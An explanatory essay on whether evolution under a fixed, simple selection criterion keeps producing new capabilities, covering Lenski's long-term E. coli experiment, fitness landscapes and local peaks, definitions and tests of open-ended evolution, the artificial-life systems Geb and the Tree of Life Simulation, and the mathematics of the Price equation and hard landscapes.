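# Does evolution toward one fixed, simple goal keep producing new capabilities?

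## The question and the ideas it rests on

The microbiologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) in February 1988 with twelve flasks of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask of the same weak glucose solution. The cells multiply about a hundredfold, use up the glucose and sit idle until the next transfer. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* lists a few interruptions, including the pandemic in 2020 and moves between laboratories, but the routine has not changed. The populations had reached 82,000 generations when the team restarted them at Michigan State in September 2025, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli*.

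Saying that the bacteria in the experiment "keep evolving" could mean several things. Mutations may keep accumulating in their DNA, even if none of them help. The cells' advantage over their ancestors in competing for glucose may keep growing. They may gain an ability their ancestors lacked entirely, such as living on a different food. Or they may become more capable in general, so that they would also do well in places where they have never lived. The dispute is over which of these changes selection toward one simple, fixed goal can produce, and for how long.

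### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. The differences arise regardless of whether they are useful. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this for *E. coli* in 1943, when they found that mutations protecting the bacteria from a virus could occur before the bacteria had met the virus. Lenski (2017) points out in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that selection explains why the resistant mutants spread after the exposure, but not where they came from. A selection rule can therefore only keep or discard the variants that mutation supplies. It does not help a new ability evolve if no available mutation produces it, or if the mutants that have it leave fewer descendants.

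Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, divides evolution into steps that every evolving system carries out, whether it is made of cells or computer code. The system builds an individual from its genetic description, then evaluates it. This evaluation determines whether and how often the individual reproduces. The system then copies the successful individuals with variation. A *fixed criterion* is a rule of evaluation that stays the same for the whole run.

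*Fitness* is how well a variant does under the criterion being applied. For an organism, this usually means *relative fitness*, its success in direct competition with a reference strain, often its own ancestor. To measure this in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) mixed an evolved population with a reference strain whose colonies are a different colour, counted both, let them grow together for three days and counted again. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. At a relative fitness of 1.7, the evolved cells double 1.7 times while the reference cells double once. If both start at a million, the reference cells reach two million and the evolved cells about 3.25 million.

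A high relative fitness does not mean that a population is growing. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, uses a slightly different formula, which compares the factors by which the two types multiply, and applies it to a habitat with room for exactly two million individuals. Ancestor and descendant start at a million each. After a while there are 1,259,260 descendants and 740,740 ancestors, so the evolved type is 70% fitter, but the total population has not grown. Once the ancestor has died out, each survivor on average only replaces itself, and an observer who arrives then will see no sign of the 70% advantage. The bacteria in the LTEE are a real example of how competitive success can differ from population growth. The evolved populations outnumber the ancestor in a shared flask, but, as Kokko notes, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone (the evolved cells are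 larger).

### The fitness landscape and the local peak

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb through hilly country. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) sets out the modern version, in which a *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single position. Where selection is strong and mutations are rare, the whole population behaves much like one walker. A fitter neighbour appears and takes over, and the next step starts from there. The walk ends at a *local peak*, a variant that no single available mutation improves. There may be a far better variant elsewhere in the landscape, but the walker can't reach it by uphill steps.

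Strings of four binary digits are enough to show this. There are sixteen of them, each with four neighbours. The scores below come from the "4-bit trap", a standard test problem for search algorithms. *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* defines the score as 4 if all four digits are 1, and otherwise as 3 minus the number of 1s.

| Number of 1s | Strings | Score |
|---|---|---|
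| 0 | 0000 | 3 |
| 1 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 2 |
| 2 | 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 | 1 |
| 3 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 0 |
| 4 | 1111 | 4 |

Suppose a walk starts at 0110, which scores 1. Two of its neighbours have three 1s and score 0, and the other two have a single 1 and score 2. The population moves to one of the better ones, say 0100. From there the only improvement is 0000, which scores 3. All four neighbours of 0000 score 2, so the walk ends there. A mutant would have to flip all four digits at once to reach the best string, 1111, without passing through a worse one. If each digit has a 1% chance of flipping per copy, that happens once in a hundred million copies.

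If the walk starts from a random string and is equally likely to move to any fitter neighbour, it fails seven times in eight, ending at 0000. It reaches 1111 only if it starts there, or if it starts at a string with three 1s and takes the one step out of four that leads to 1111.

The trap exists because changing a digit from 0 to 1 lowers the score unless the other three digits are already 1. Geneticists call this *sign epistasis*, meaning that whether a mutation helps or harms depends on which other mutations are present. Without it, there would be no local peaks to get stuck on. For example, if the score were the number of 1s, it would rise at every step from 0000 to 1111, whichever of the 24 possible orders the digits were changed in.

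*A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* explains that computer scientists introduced deceptive problems like this one to test the limits of their algorithms. We therefore shouldn't assume that the trap is a typical landscape. Its main feature does occur in nature, though. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) describes an animal virus in which, for five of fifteen pairs of mutations, having both mutations made the virus less fit than having either one alone.

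Real populations can also keep improving where the lone walker would get stuck. In a large population, some inferior mutants survive for a while in small numbers, and one of them may pick up a second mutation that makes it better than the type on the peak. Real genomes are also much longer than four digits. A single gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 4<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, so there may nearly always be an uphill step left. Whether and how soon a population under a fixed criterion stops improving therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the picture of peaks.

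### A fixed criterion can set a changing task

In the example, somebody wrote the table of scores, and a string's score depends only on the string. Breeding programmes and most evolutionary algorithms use this kind of criterion. The experimenter chooses what to select for and keeps the individuals that have the most of it. Taylor argues that if the evaluation is static and individuals do not affect one another, the population will move to a local optimum and stay at or near it.

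The researchers running the LTEE fixed the medium, the temperature and the daily transfer, but they don't score the cells. Cells succeed by leaving more descendants than others in the next flask. That criterion is simple, but what a cell must do to meet it depends on which other cells are in the flask. At first a mutant had to outgrow the ancestor. Later it had to outgrow the ancestor's improved descendants, which was harder. The geneticist Ronald Fisher called this a deterioration of the environment. Kokko remarks that the phrase has misled readers ever since, because what gets worse for any one genotype is the competition.

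The task can also change in kind. Lenski describes two lineages that have coexisted in one of the twelve populations for more than 40,000 generations. One competes better for glucose, while the other is better at using acetate, a waste product that the cells release into the medium. The population created a second way to survive even though the selection criterion had not changed.

The criterion is the rule for who reproduces, and the *task* is what a variant has to do to satisfy that rule in its present surroundings. A fixed table of scores fixes both, at least as long as the test material stays the same, whereas "leave more descendants" fixes only the criterion.

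In *coevolution*, each evolving lineage is part of the environment that selects the others. Steve Paterson and colleagues tested how this affects the pace of change, in an experiment that Lenski summarises. They grew a virus on bacteria that could evolve in response, and the same virus on bacteria that they kept replacing from an unevolved stock. The virus's genome evolved faster with the coevolving bacteria, and the replicate populations differed more from one another.

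The four-digit strings show how this can matter. Suppose a parasite adapts, after a delay, to whichever string the population carries and lowers that string's score by 2 points. A population at 0000 then drops from 3 points to 1 point, so a string with a single 1, such as 0001, spreads because it scores 2 points. The parasite then adapts to 0001, whose score falls to 0.

What happens next depends on how the population moves. If it always moves to its best neighbour, it returns to 0000, which is free of the parasite again and worth 3, and it keeps leaving and returning forever without producing anything new. If it instead moves to any fitter neighbour at random, it wanders, because every string except 1111 is worse than all four of its neighbours when the parasite is on it. Starting from 0000, it reaches 1111 after about 21 steps on average and stays there, because 1111 is worth 2 even with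 the parasite and its neighbours are worth 0.

A changing task can free a population from a local peak, but it can also drive the population in circles. Szendro and colleagues mention a real example of the helpful effect, an experiment in which HIV-1 could adapt to one type of host cell only by way of another. Taylor cautions that even helpful changes in the landscape only keep a population exploring what its building blocks already allow, without adding new possibilities. He suggests that new kinds of ability can come from the components themselves, for instance when a structure that evolved for one use turns out to have a second property that is useful for something else.

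### Three questions

"Does it keep evolving?" can now give way to questions that an experiment can answer one at a time:

1. Does the score keep rising?
2. Do new capabilities keep appearing, that is, things a lineage can do that its ancestors could not do at all?
3. Do the abilities carry over to tasks that the criterion never tested?

When there is no explicit score, the first question must be how fit a population is relative to a fixed reference. A series of wins, each over the previous type, can't replace that comparison. In a yeast experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams, which Lenski recounts, type B displaced A and type C displaced B, yet A could beat C. Selection drove every replacement, but fitness fell over the long run.

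Fitness can keep rising without new capabilities appearing. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000 of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), Lenski and colleagues found rising fitness in all nine populations they tested. But only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although citrate had been in every flask since the first day, while the others kept getting better at growing on glucose.

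A yes to the second question also doesn't imply a yes to the third. Szendro and colleagues show a measured landscape with the same sixteen strings as the example above, where each digit now stands for the presence or absence of one mutation in a malaria gene for drug resistance. The string 1111, which has all four mutations, gives the strongest resistance but not the fastest growth when the drug is absent. A population that evolved to 1111 under treatment would have gained an ability its ancestors lacked, but some of its rivals would outgrow it without the drug, a condition in which it had not been tested.

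These distinctions matter for AI because developers also improve systems by selecting on a score. A program generates altered versions of some code, sometimes its own, and the versions that score best on a test go into the next round. A rising score answers only the first question, but anyone who hopes or fears that such a process will produce general capability needs the answer to all three to be yes. If the three answers tend to be the same, a modest, harmless-looking objective could be enough to produce a broadly capable system. If they tend to differ, steady improvement on one test is weak evidence about anything except that test.

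## What would count as open-ended: definitions and tests

Biologists agree on how to measure fitness in a flask, but they agree less on how to tell whether new capabilities keep appearing. Most attempts to find a test come from artificial life, a field whose researchers build evolving systems out of software, robots or chemicals and hope to match nature's inventiveness. They call this goal *open-ended evolution*. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, loosely define an open-ended system as one that can produce a continual stream of novel organisms instead of settling into a state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Their paper came out of a workshop in York, and they found little agreement in the field on a more exact definition.

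Some definitions describe what an open-ended system does, while others describe what is supposed to make it do so. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed as necessary in 2014. One is that the evolution of individuals must create new opportunities to qualify for reproduction. Including this condition in the definition rules out a fixed table of scores before any experiment is run. At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo argued that such feedback might not be necessary, and that a fitness landscape with many qualitatively different solutions, reachable by small changes, could be enough. Testing which view is right requires a definition that refers only to what the system produces.

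### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised *evolutionary activity statistics* in the early 1990s. The idea is that a population that keeps inventing useful things should keep acquiring new parts and hold on to them. Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, sets out the quantities:

- A *component* is whatever the researcher chooses to count, such as a gene, an individual or a species.
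- A component's *activity* is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far. It reads 0 while the component is absent.
- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Total cumulative activity* is the sum of the activities of all components present. Dividing it by diversity gives the mean, and the middle value is the median.
- *New activity* is the sum of only those activities that lie between a lower and an upper limit, divided by diversity. The lower limit screens out components that have not lasted long enough to have proved useful, and the upper limit screens out old ones.

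Suppose a population starts with two genes, A and B. A third gene, C, arises by mutation at step 3, and B dies out after that step. Let the limits for new activity be 2 and 3.

| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total | Median | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
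| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The total falls only at step 4, when B disappears along with its 3 points. If A and C survive and nothing else arises, the total will rise by 2 at every step forever, even though the population has stopped changing, so a growing total isn't enough to pass the test. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) distinguishes systems with no adaptive activity (class 1), bounded activity (class 2) and unbounded activity (class 3). Class 3 requires total activity to grow without bound while new activity stays positive. The toy population fails from step 6 on because its new activity is 0.

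Genes can also last by luck. To allow for this in an artificial system, researchers run a *shadow*, a copy of the population that has a birth or death whenever the real one does, but in which chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and die. Bedau and Packard ran the shadow alongside the real population from beginning to end. Channon objects that the two drift apart, so after a long run the shadow shows how luck affects random genomes, which is poor evidence of how it would affect evolved ones. He therefore resets the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals and compares the two gene by gene. A gene's *normalised activity* rises by one when the gene is present only in the real population, falls by one when it is present only in the shadow, and otherwise stays the same.

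Suppose someone resets the toy shadow after every step. A vanishes from the shadow at steps 2, 4 and 6, while B and C survive there whenever they survive in the real population. C still gets one point at step 3, because it has just arisen and the shadow doesn't have it yet. At step 6, A has a normalised activity of 3 and C has 1, compared with raw figures of 6 and 4. Selection was preserving A, but C would probably have survived without it.

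A useless gene is as likely to gain a point as to lose one, so its normalised activity fluctuates around zero. Channon sets a threshold by taking the most negative value that any gene reaches in a run and reversing its sign. A gene counts as adaptive only after its activity reaches this threshold, and it counts as new only the first time it does so. With a threshold of 2, A would count as new at step 4 and C would never count.

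Channon also requires the median activity to grow, not just the mean. If one of three genes lasts forever while new mutants replace the other two at every step, the activities after 1,000 steps are 1,000, 1 and 1. The mean is 334, but the median is still 1.

### Kinds of novelty

The activity statistics show that something useful has appeared and persisted, but not what it is. The York workshop therefore listed several kinds of open-endedness. A population may keep producing new adaptations or new kinds of entities. It may keep going through *major transitions*, in which entities that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. It may keep getting better at evolving. Its members or their interactions may also keep getting more complex.

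Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, found that these categories overlapped and replaced them with four, named after a workshop in Tokyo: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability, major transitions, and *semantic evolution*, in which meanings change, as with the tags people attach to photographs on a website. They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but think some such qualification is necessary because a very simple model by Hintze endlessly generates new entities that are all statistically much the same.

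Taylor sorts novelties by how much of our description of a system they force us to change. His examples come from simulated creatures:

- An *exploratory* novelty fits the existing description, such as a limb of a length not seen before.
- An *expansive* novelty requires a new description but no new concepts, such as legs in a world where creatures have so far only slithered.
- A *transformational* novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where all movement has been on the ground.

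Exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty each produce their own form of open-endedness if adaptive novelties of that kind keep appearing. Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, whose scheme Taylor adapted, did not count exploratory novelty as open-ended. Taylor does, because even a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to reach all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. A new capability will usually be expansive or transformational, while a faster version of an old behaviour is exploratory.

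The MODES toolbox ("measurements of open-ended dynamics in evolving systems"), by Emily Dolson and colleagues, contains four measures, which Dolson had earlier presented at York as barriers that might hold a system back. *Change potential* is how much the make-up of the population should change over an interval. *Novelty potential* is how many entirely new strategies should arise. *Complexity potential* is how much the complexity of the most complex individual should increase, and *ecological potential* is how much meaningful diversity should increase. A system can't have novelty potential without change potential, and it needs novelty potential to have either of the other two.

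In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) measured these three properties in digital organisms, which are groups of cells that run small programs. To estimate a program's complexity, they disabled its instructions one at a time, made each altered version compete with the original, and counted the instructions whose removal significantly changed fitness. They followed one population through ten distinct body forms and found that the three properties were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. Although this is a single case, picked from 40 populations for its unusual shape, it shows that one of the three can't always serve as a measure of the others.

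### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness without mentioning evolution. A system produces a sequence of items, which might be organisms, designs or successive versions of a program. An observer looks at the first *t* items and tries to predict item *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the size of the error, and E for its average over chance. For this observer, the system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

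- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always on its way.
- *Learnability*: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Having seen more items always helps in predicting the later ones.

The paper uses the example of a television to explain why both are necessary. If the television shows only random static, the observer gradually learns how the static is distributed, and after that nothing is novel. If somebody keeps switching to random channels, there is always something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

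A system can meet this definition and still be narrow. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, who can learn from its play but still lose to later versions. But everything it discovers is about Go. So for an open-ended system, the answer to the third question, whether abilities carry over to other tasks, may still be no.

### Four hard cases

Four simple imaginary systems show how these definitions differ. The *counter* is a lineage that carries a number, which goes up by one each generation and doesn't affect survival. The *noise* system is one in which every individual is a new random string. The *creeper* is a population that gets slightly better at the same behaviour for ever. The *one-off* makes a single large innovation, such as flight, and then stops changing.

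| Case | Activity statistics, counting genes | York list | Taylor's kinds | MODES | Novel and learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Fails: no number lasts | Fails: not adaptive | Fails: not adaptive | Change only | Depends on the observer |
| Noise | Fails: no string lasts | Fails: not adaptive | Fails: not adaptive | Change only | Fails: later items are no harder to predict |
| Creeper | Passes on raw counts | Passes: new adaptations | Exploratory only | Change only | Depends on the observer |
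| One-off | Fails: new activity returns to 0 | Fails: not ongoing | One transformational novelty | Novelty once | Fails: no later surprises |

The counter's result in the last column depends on the observer. An observer who has worked out the rule predicts every number perfectly and finds nothing novel. Another observer might always guess that future numbers will equal the last one seen. After ten numbers, this observer is off by 90 on the hundredth and by 190 on the two-hundredth, so the sequence is novel. After fifty numbers, the error on the hundredth falls to 50, so the sequence is also learnable. A program that counts therefore meets the definition of open-endedness for this observer.

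A version of the counter with selection is a hard case for the activity statistics. At York, Channon pointed out that if the environment favours longer strings of digits, new adaptive traits will keep evolving for ever. He thinks real open-endedness must therefore also involve a growing accumulation of adaptive success. Whether the strings accumulate anything depends on what we count. Suppose the population gains one digit per step. If we count whole strings as components, each lasts one step and the total activity is always 1. If we count positions in the string, each position lasts once it is filled, so the total after ten steps is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 and keeps growing. The shadow should correct for this growth. A position that every string already has will rarely vanish under random selection between two resets, so its normalised activity levels off. The median then levels off too, and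 the strings fail Channon's revised test.

The creeper and the one-off are the most useful cases for the question of what a fixed criterion can produce. The creeper never does anything its ancestors could not do, but it passes some of the tests. The one-off gains a new capability and passes none of them, because all the definitions require novelty that continues. Taylor and colleagues explicitly say that neither a single new adaptation nor a single major transition is open-ended evolution, though documenting one can be a significant achievement. A verdict of "open-ended" or "not open-ended" therefore doesn't show whether a population has gained a new capability, and somebody has to look at what the organisms can do to find out.

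### Geb and the Tree of Life Simulation

Channon's program Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3 without human intervention during the run. Its world is a 20-by-20 grid with at most one agent in each square. A string of bits directs the growth of each agent's neural network, which receives its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Geb does not score the agents. At the start of the run, every agent's string is a single 0, and strings get longer or shorter as agents reproduce.

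In every run, agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time, and their signals kept one another active. Then "rebels" evolved, which used these signals to turn towards the dominant agents and attack them. Channon could say little about later agents except that they differed from the earlier ones.

For the activity statistics, Channon's components were the genetic rules that help build an agent's network, excluding some parts of each rule where mutations often have no effect. One typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Geb passed the original test in 17 of 20 runs. Channon then raised his objections to that test and applied the revised version to 20 new runs. In 15 of them, the normalised total and median kept growing and new activity stayed positive. In three others the population nearly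 died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. He attributes these failures to the population's small size.

The result shows that selection kept adding and preserving new rules, but not that the agents kept gaining new capabilities. Channon himself calls the difficulty of identifying new behaviours a significant weakness of Geb. The result also isn't evidence about a fixed table of scores, because what an agent must do to survive changes with its opponents, even though the rules of Geb's world never change.

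Andrew Stout and Lee Spector looked at simpler criteria when they tried to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems, but every attempt failed. Channon reports that they found simple fitness functions seemed to force a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them, and concluded that doing both would require a function that keeps changing in ways that leave old innovations useful. This judgement rests on a series of failed attempts and doesn't prove that no fixed function could do both.

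Others have claimed to reach class 3 with simpler systems. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built toy models meant to show unbounded activity, but found them so underwhelming that he concluded the definition was missing something. Channon disputes that the models passed, because one produced less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their initial growth.

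The Tree of Life Simulation shows how much the shadow can matter. Its agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. Their heritable traits are numbers such as speed, maximum energy and lifespan. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) used the first three steps of a method that Channon (2024) put together in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. They treated each value of a trait ("speed = 3") as a gene.

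The simulation ran 20 times for two million steps each. Raw total activity seemed to grow without bound in eight runs, which would have looked open-ended without the shadow for comparison. It levelled off in four runs and was unclear in the other eight. After normalisation against the shadow, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. In the run presented as typical, the normalised totals even fell below zero. According to the paper, this may be because random selection allows more diversity, so that many genes exist only in the shadow.

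de Pinho and Sinapayen caution that they classified the curves by eye, and that the simulation might pass if the components were individuals or species, or with different settings. The choice of genes does limit what they could have found. A new value of speed is an exploratory novelty at most, so even a pass would not have revealed a new kind of behaviour.

### What to count and who is watching

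Both studies had to decide in advance what counts as a component. David Ackley objected at York that this makes major transitions undetectable. If a researcher counts cells and the cells join to form bodies, the bodies don't appear in the data. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, add that a component can take on a new function while its activity keeps rising as before.

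One response is to let the components emerge from the data. Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents by Bedau and others in which a learning algorithm identified new clusters of technology as they formed. The study counted a cluster as interesting if it was statistically strong enough to detect. This method works for a large archive of text. For simulations, Ackley himself suggests defining only the physics and chemistry and then looking for whatever units form.

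The definition of Hughes and colleagues has no components, but it depends on the observer. They accept this and regard humans as the most important observers because the aim is to produce things that people value. They also require the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Even so, the observer's limits affect the result. In their example, a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles finds the series open-ended only until their memory is full. The reader then forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule.

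Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that measuring open-endedness makes sense. According to the summary in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), they argue that a truly open-ended system will eventually move outside any measure defined in advance. Hughes and colleagues reply that measurement is possible and important if it is relative to an outside observer. The objection is strongest against a single lasting score of open-endedness and weaker against a record of particular abilities, because researchers can add a new test whenever an unexpected ability turns up.

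### No finite run can prove "unbounded"

Every class 3 verdict describes something as unbounded, but every run ends. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show in finite time that a quantity will grow without limit. For example, suppose one score gains 1/*n* at its *n*th step, and another gains 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>. The first has no ceiling, while the second can never exceed about 100.6. After a million steps they have reached 14.4 and 13.5, and both are still rising. With any plausible amount of experimental noise, nobody could tell from these curves which score has a limit.

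Taylor and colleagues suggest fitting bounded and unbounded functions to the data and comparing the fits, as Lenski's group did for the fitness of its bacteria. This can show that a particular kind of levelling off is unlikely, but it can't exclude a ceiling far beyond the data, as in the example of the two scores. They also recommend more modest claims, such as that a quantity grew without levelling off up to a stated generation. Hughes and colleagues include such a limit in their definition by calling a system finitely open-ended up to a certain time. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

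Some of the workshop's participants thought it sensible to assume that artificial systems are unbounded and need only more time and space, and to look for reasons why a given system might be bounded. Others thought the systems lacked something essential. Ackley's idea of *indefinite scalability* offers a way to test this. If a quantity has stopped growing, the researcher enlarges the world, the population or the memory, checks whether the quantity reaches a higher level, and then repeats the process. A finite series of enlargements can't prove that growth is unbounded, but it can show whether the limit came from the computer or from the evolutionary process.

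Channon has tried this with Geb. Packard and colleagues report that when he increased the length of the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent together, the complexity of the most complex agents grew only logarithmically. For example, if doubling both adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires making both about a thousand times as large.

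## Mathematical results on selection toward a fixed goal

No experiment can run forever, but a proof can cover every generation of a model at once. The oldest argument of this kind concludes that evolution on a fixed landscape must come to a stop. It has three premises:

1. Each genotype has one fitness, which never changes.
2. There are finitely many genotypes.
3. The population only ever moves to a strictly fitter genotype.

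Because every step raises fitness, the population can never return to a genotype it has left. With *n* genes that each have two forms, there are 2<sup>n</sup> genotypes, so the population can take at most 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 steps before it stops at a local peak. On a landscape of four-digit binary strings, it stops within 15 steps.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, notes that biologists have often gone further and assumed that populations are already at a peak. Sewall Wright wrote in 1932 that selection would "easily carry the species to the nearest peak". The argument doesn't support this, because its limit on the time, 2<sup>n</sup> − 1, is too large to be useful. For a hundred genes, the limit is more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

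The first premise fails when organisms change the conditions they live in, so Kaznatcheev treats a static landscape as accurate only over short to moderate periods. The second premise fails if genomes can grow without limit. Taylor notes that a longer genome can, but need not, specify a more complicated organism.

The third premise requires that one beneficial mutation take over before the next arises. According to Kaznatcheev, this requires *M* log *M* to be far smaller than 1/*u*, where *M* is the population size and *u* is the mutation rate. With 1,000 individuals, that means far less than one mutation per 6,900 births. In larger populations, several types compete at once. The premise also fails when mutations are neutral, because a population can drift back and forth between two equally fit genotypes forever.

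### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

When several types coexist, we can follow the average of the population instead of a single walker. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the standard result for separate generations. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *x*<sub>i</sub> of the population and each of its members leaves *f*<sub>i</sub> offspring. Mean fitness is *f̄* = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be any trait of type *i*, such as its size, and *z*<sub>i</sub>′ the average of that trait among its offspring, which differs from *z*<sub>i</sub> if mutation alters the trait. Type *i* produces a share *x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>/*f̄* of the next generation, so the new mean is

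*z̄*′ = Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>/*f̄*) *z*<sub>i</sub>′.

Now write *z*<sub>i</sub>′ as *z*<sub>i</sub> + (*z*<sub>i</sub>′ − *z*<sub>i</sub>) and subtract the old mean *z̄*:

*z̄*′ − *z̄* = [Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>/*f̄* − *z̄*] + Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>/*f̄*)(*z*<sub>i</sub>′ − *z*<sub>i</sub>).

The covariance of fitness and the trait is Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub> − *f̄z̄*, so the square bracket equals Cov(*f*, *z*)/*f̄*. This gives the *Price equation*:

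*z̄*′ − *z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*)/*f̄* + Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>/*f̄*)(*z*<sub>i</sub>′ − *z*<sub>i</sub>).

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of mutation. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness. Without mutation the second term is zero, which leaves a version of Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*:

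*f̄*′ − *f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄*.

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising once every individual is as fit as the fittest type in the original population, so any further gain has to come from mutation.

Mutation can also lower mean fitness. Suppose type A leaves two offspring and type B leaves one, and 90% of the population is A. One in five of A's offspring is a B, while all of B's offspring are B. Mean fitness is 1.9 and its variance is 0.09, so selection adds 0.09/1.9 = 0.047. But A produces 94.7% of the next generation, and a fifth of those offspring have a fitness of 1 instead of 2, so mutation subtracts 0.189. Mean fitness drops to 1.76 and keeps falling towards 1.6, where 60% of the population is A and the two effects cancel. If half or more of A's offspring were B, the fitter type would die out.

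A population can therefore settle away from the highest score on offer. Harris works this out for bell-shaped peaks. Let *f*<sub>max</sub> be the height of the peak, *d* the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary, and ν the variance of mutational steps divided by the squared width of the peak. In the long run the population multiplies each generation by

*f*<sub>max</sub> × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]<sup>d/2</sup>.

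In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 with ν = 1/2 gives a factor of 1. A lower peak of height 1.6 with ν = 1/6, which makes it about 1.7 times as wide, gives 1.07. The population on the lower peak wins because fewer of its offspring have mutations that sharply reduce their fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed it.

### Peaks that a population can't reach in time

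Even if all three premises of the finite-landscape argument hold, a population may never reach a peak in practice. Computer scientists judge a search by how the number of steps grows with the number of genes, *n*. If it grows like *n*², a hundred genes need 10,000 steps, but if it grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, they need about 10<sup>30</sup>. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, calls a landscape *easy* if the number of steps a population takes to reach a local peak grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, and *hard* otherwise. Strictly speaking, hardness is a property of a family of landscapes with increasing numbers of genes, and it depends on how the population moves.

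Strimbu's simulations test a theory that Kaznatcheev published in *Genetics* in 2019. Kaznatcheev argued that hard landscapes allow open-ended evolution under a fixed criterion, because the population never runs out of uphill steps in any realistic time.

One of his constructions starts with two digits, scored 2 for 00, 3 for 01, 4 for 10 and 6 for 11. Applying his recipe once gives these scores for strings of four digits:

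| First two digits | Last two: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 01 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The only peak is 0011. A population can reach it from 0000 in two steps, through 0010, with its score rising from 2 to 3 to 16. But a population that always moves to its best neighbour goes first to 1000, which scores 4. It then passes through 1100, 1110, 1111 and 0111 and reaches 0011 on the sixth step. It has to climb the original two-digit landscape twice, because once both new digits are 1, the old peak becomes the lowest point of a copy of that landscape.

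Each additional pair of digits doubles the number of steps and then adds two more. A 20-digit string takes 2,046 steps, and a 200-digit string takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At one step per second, that would take nearly six trillion times the age of the universe, although the peak is still only two digits away from the start.

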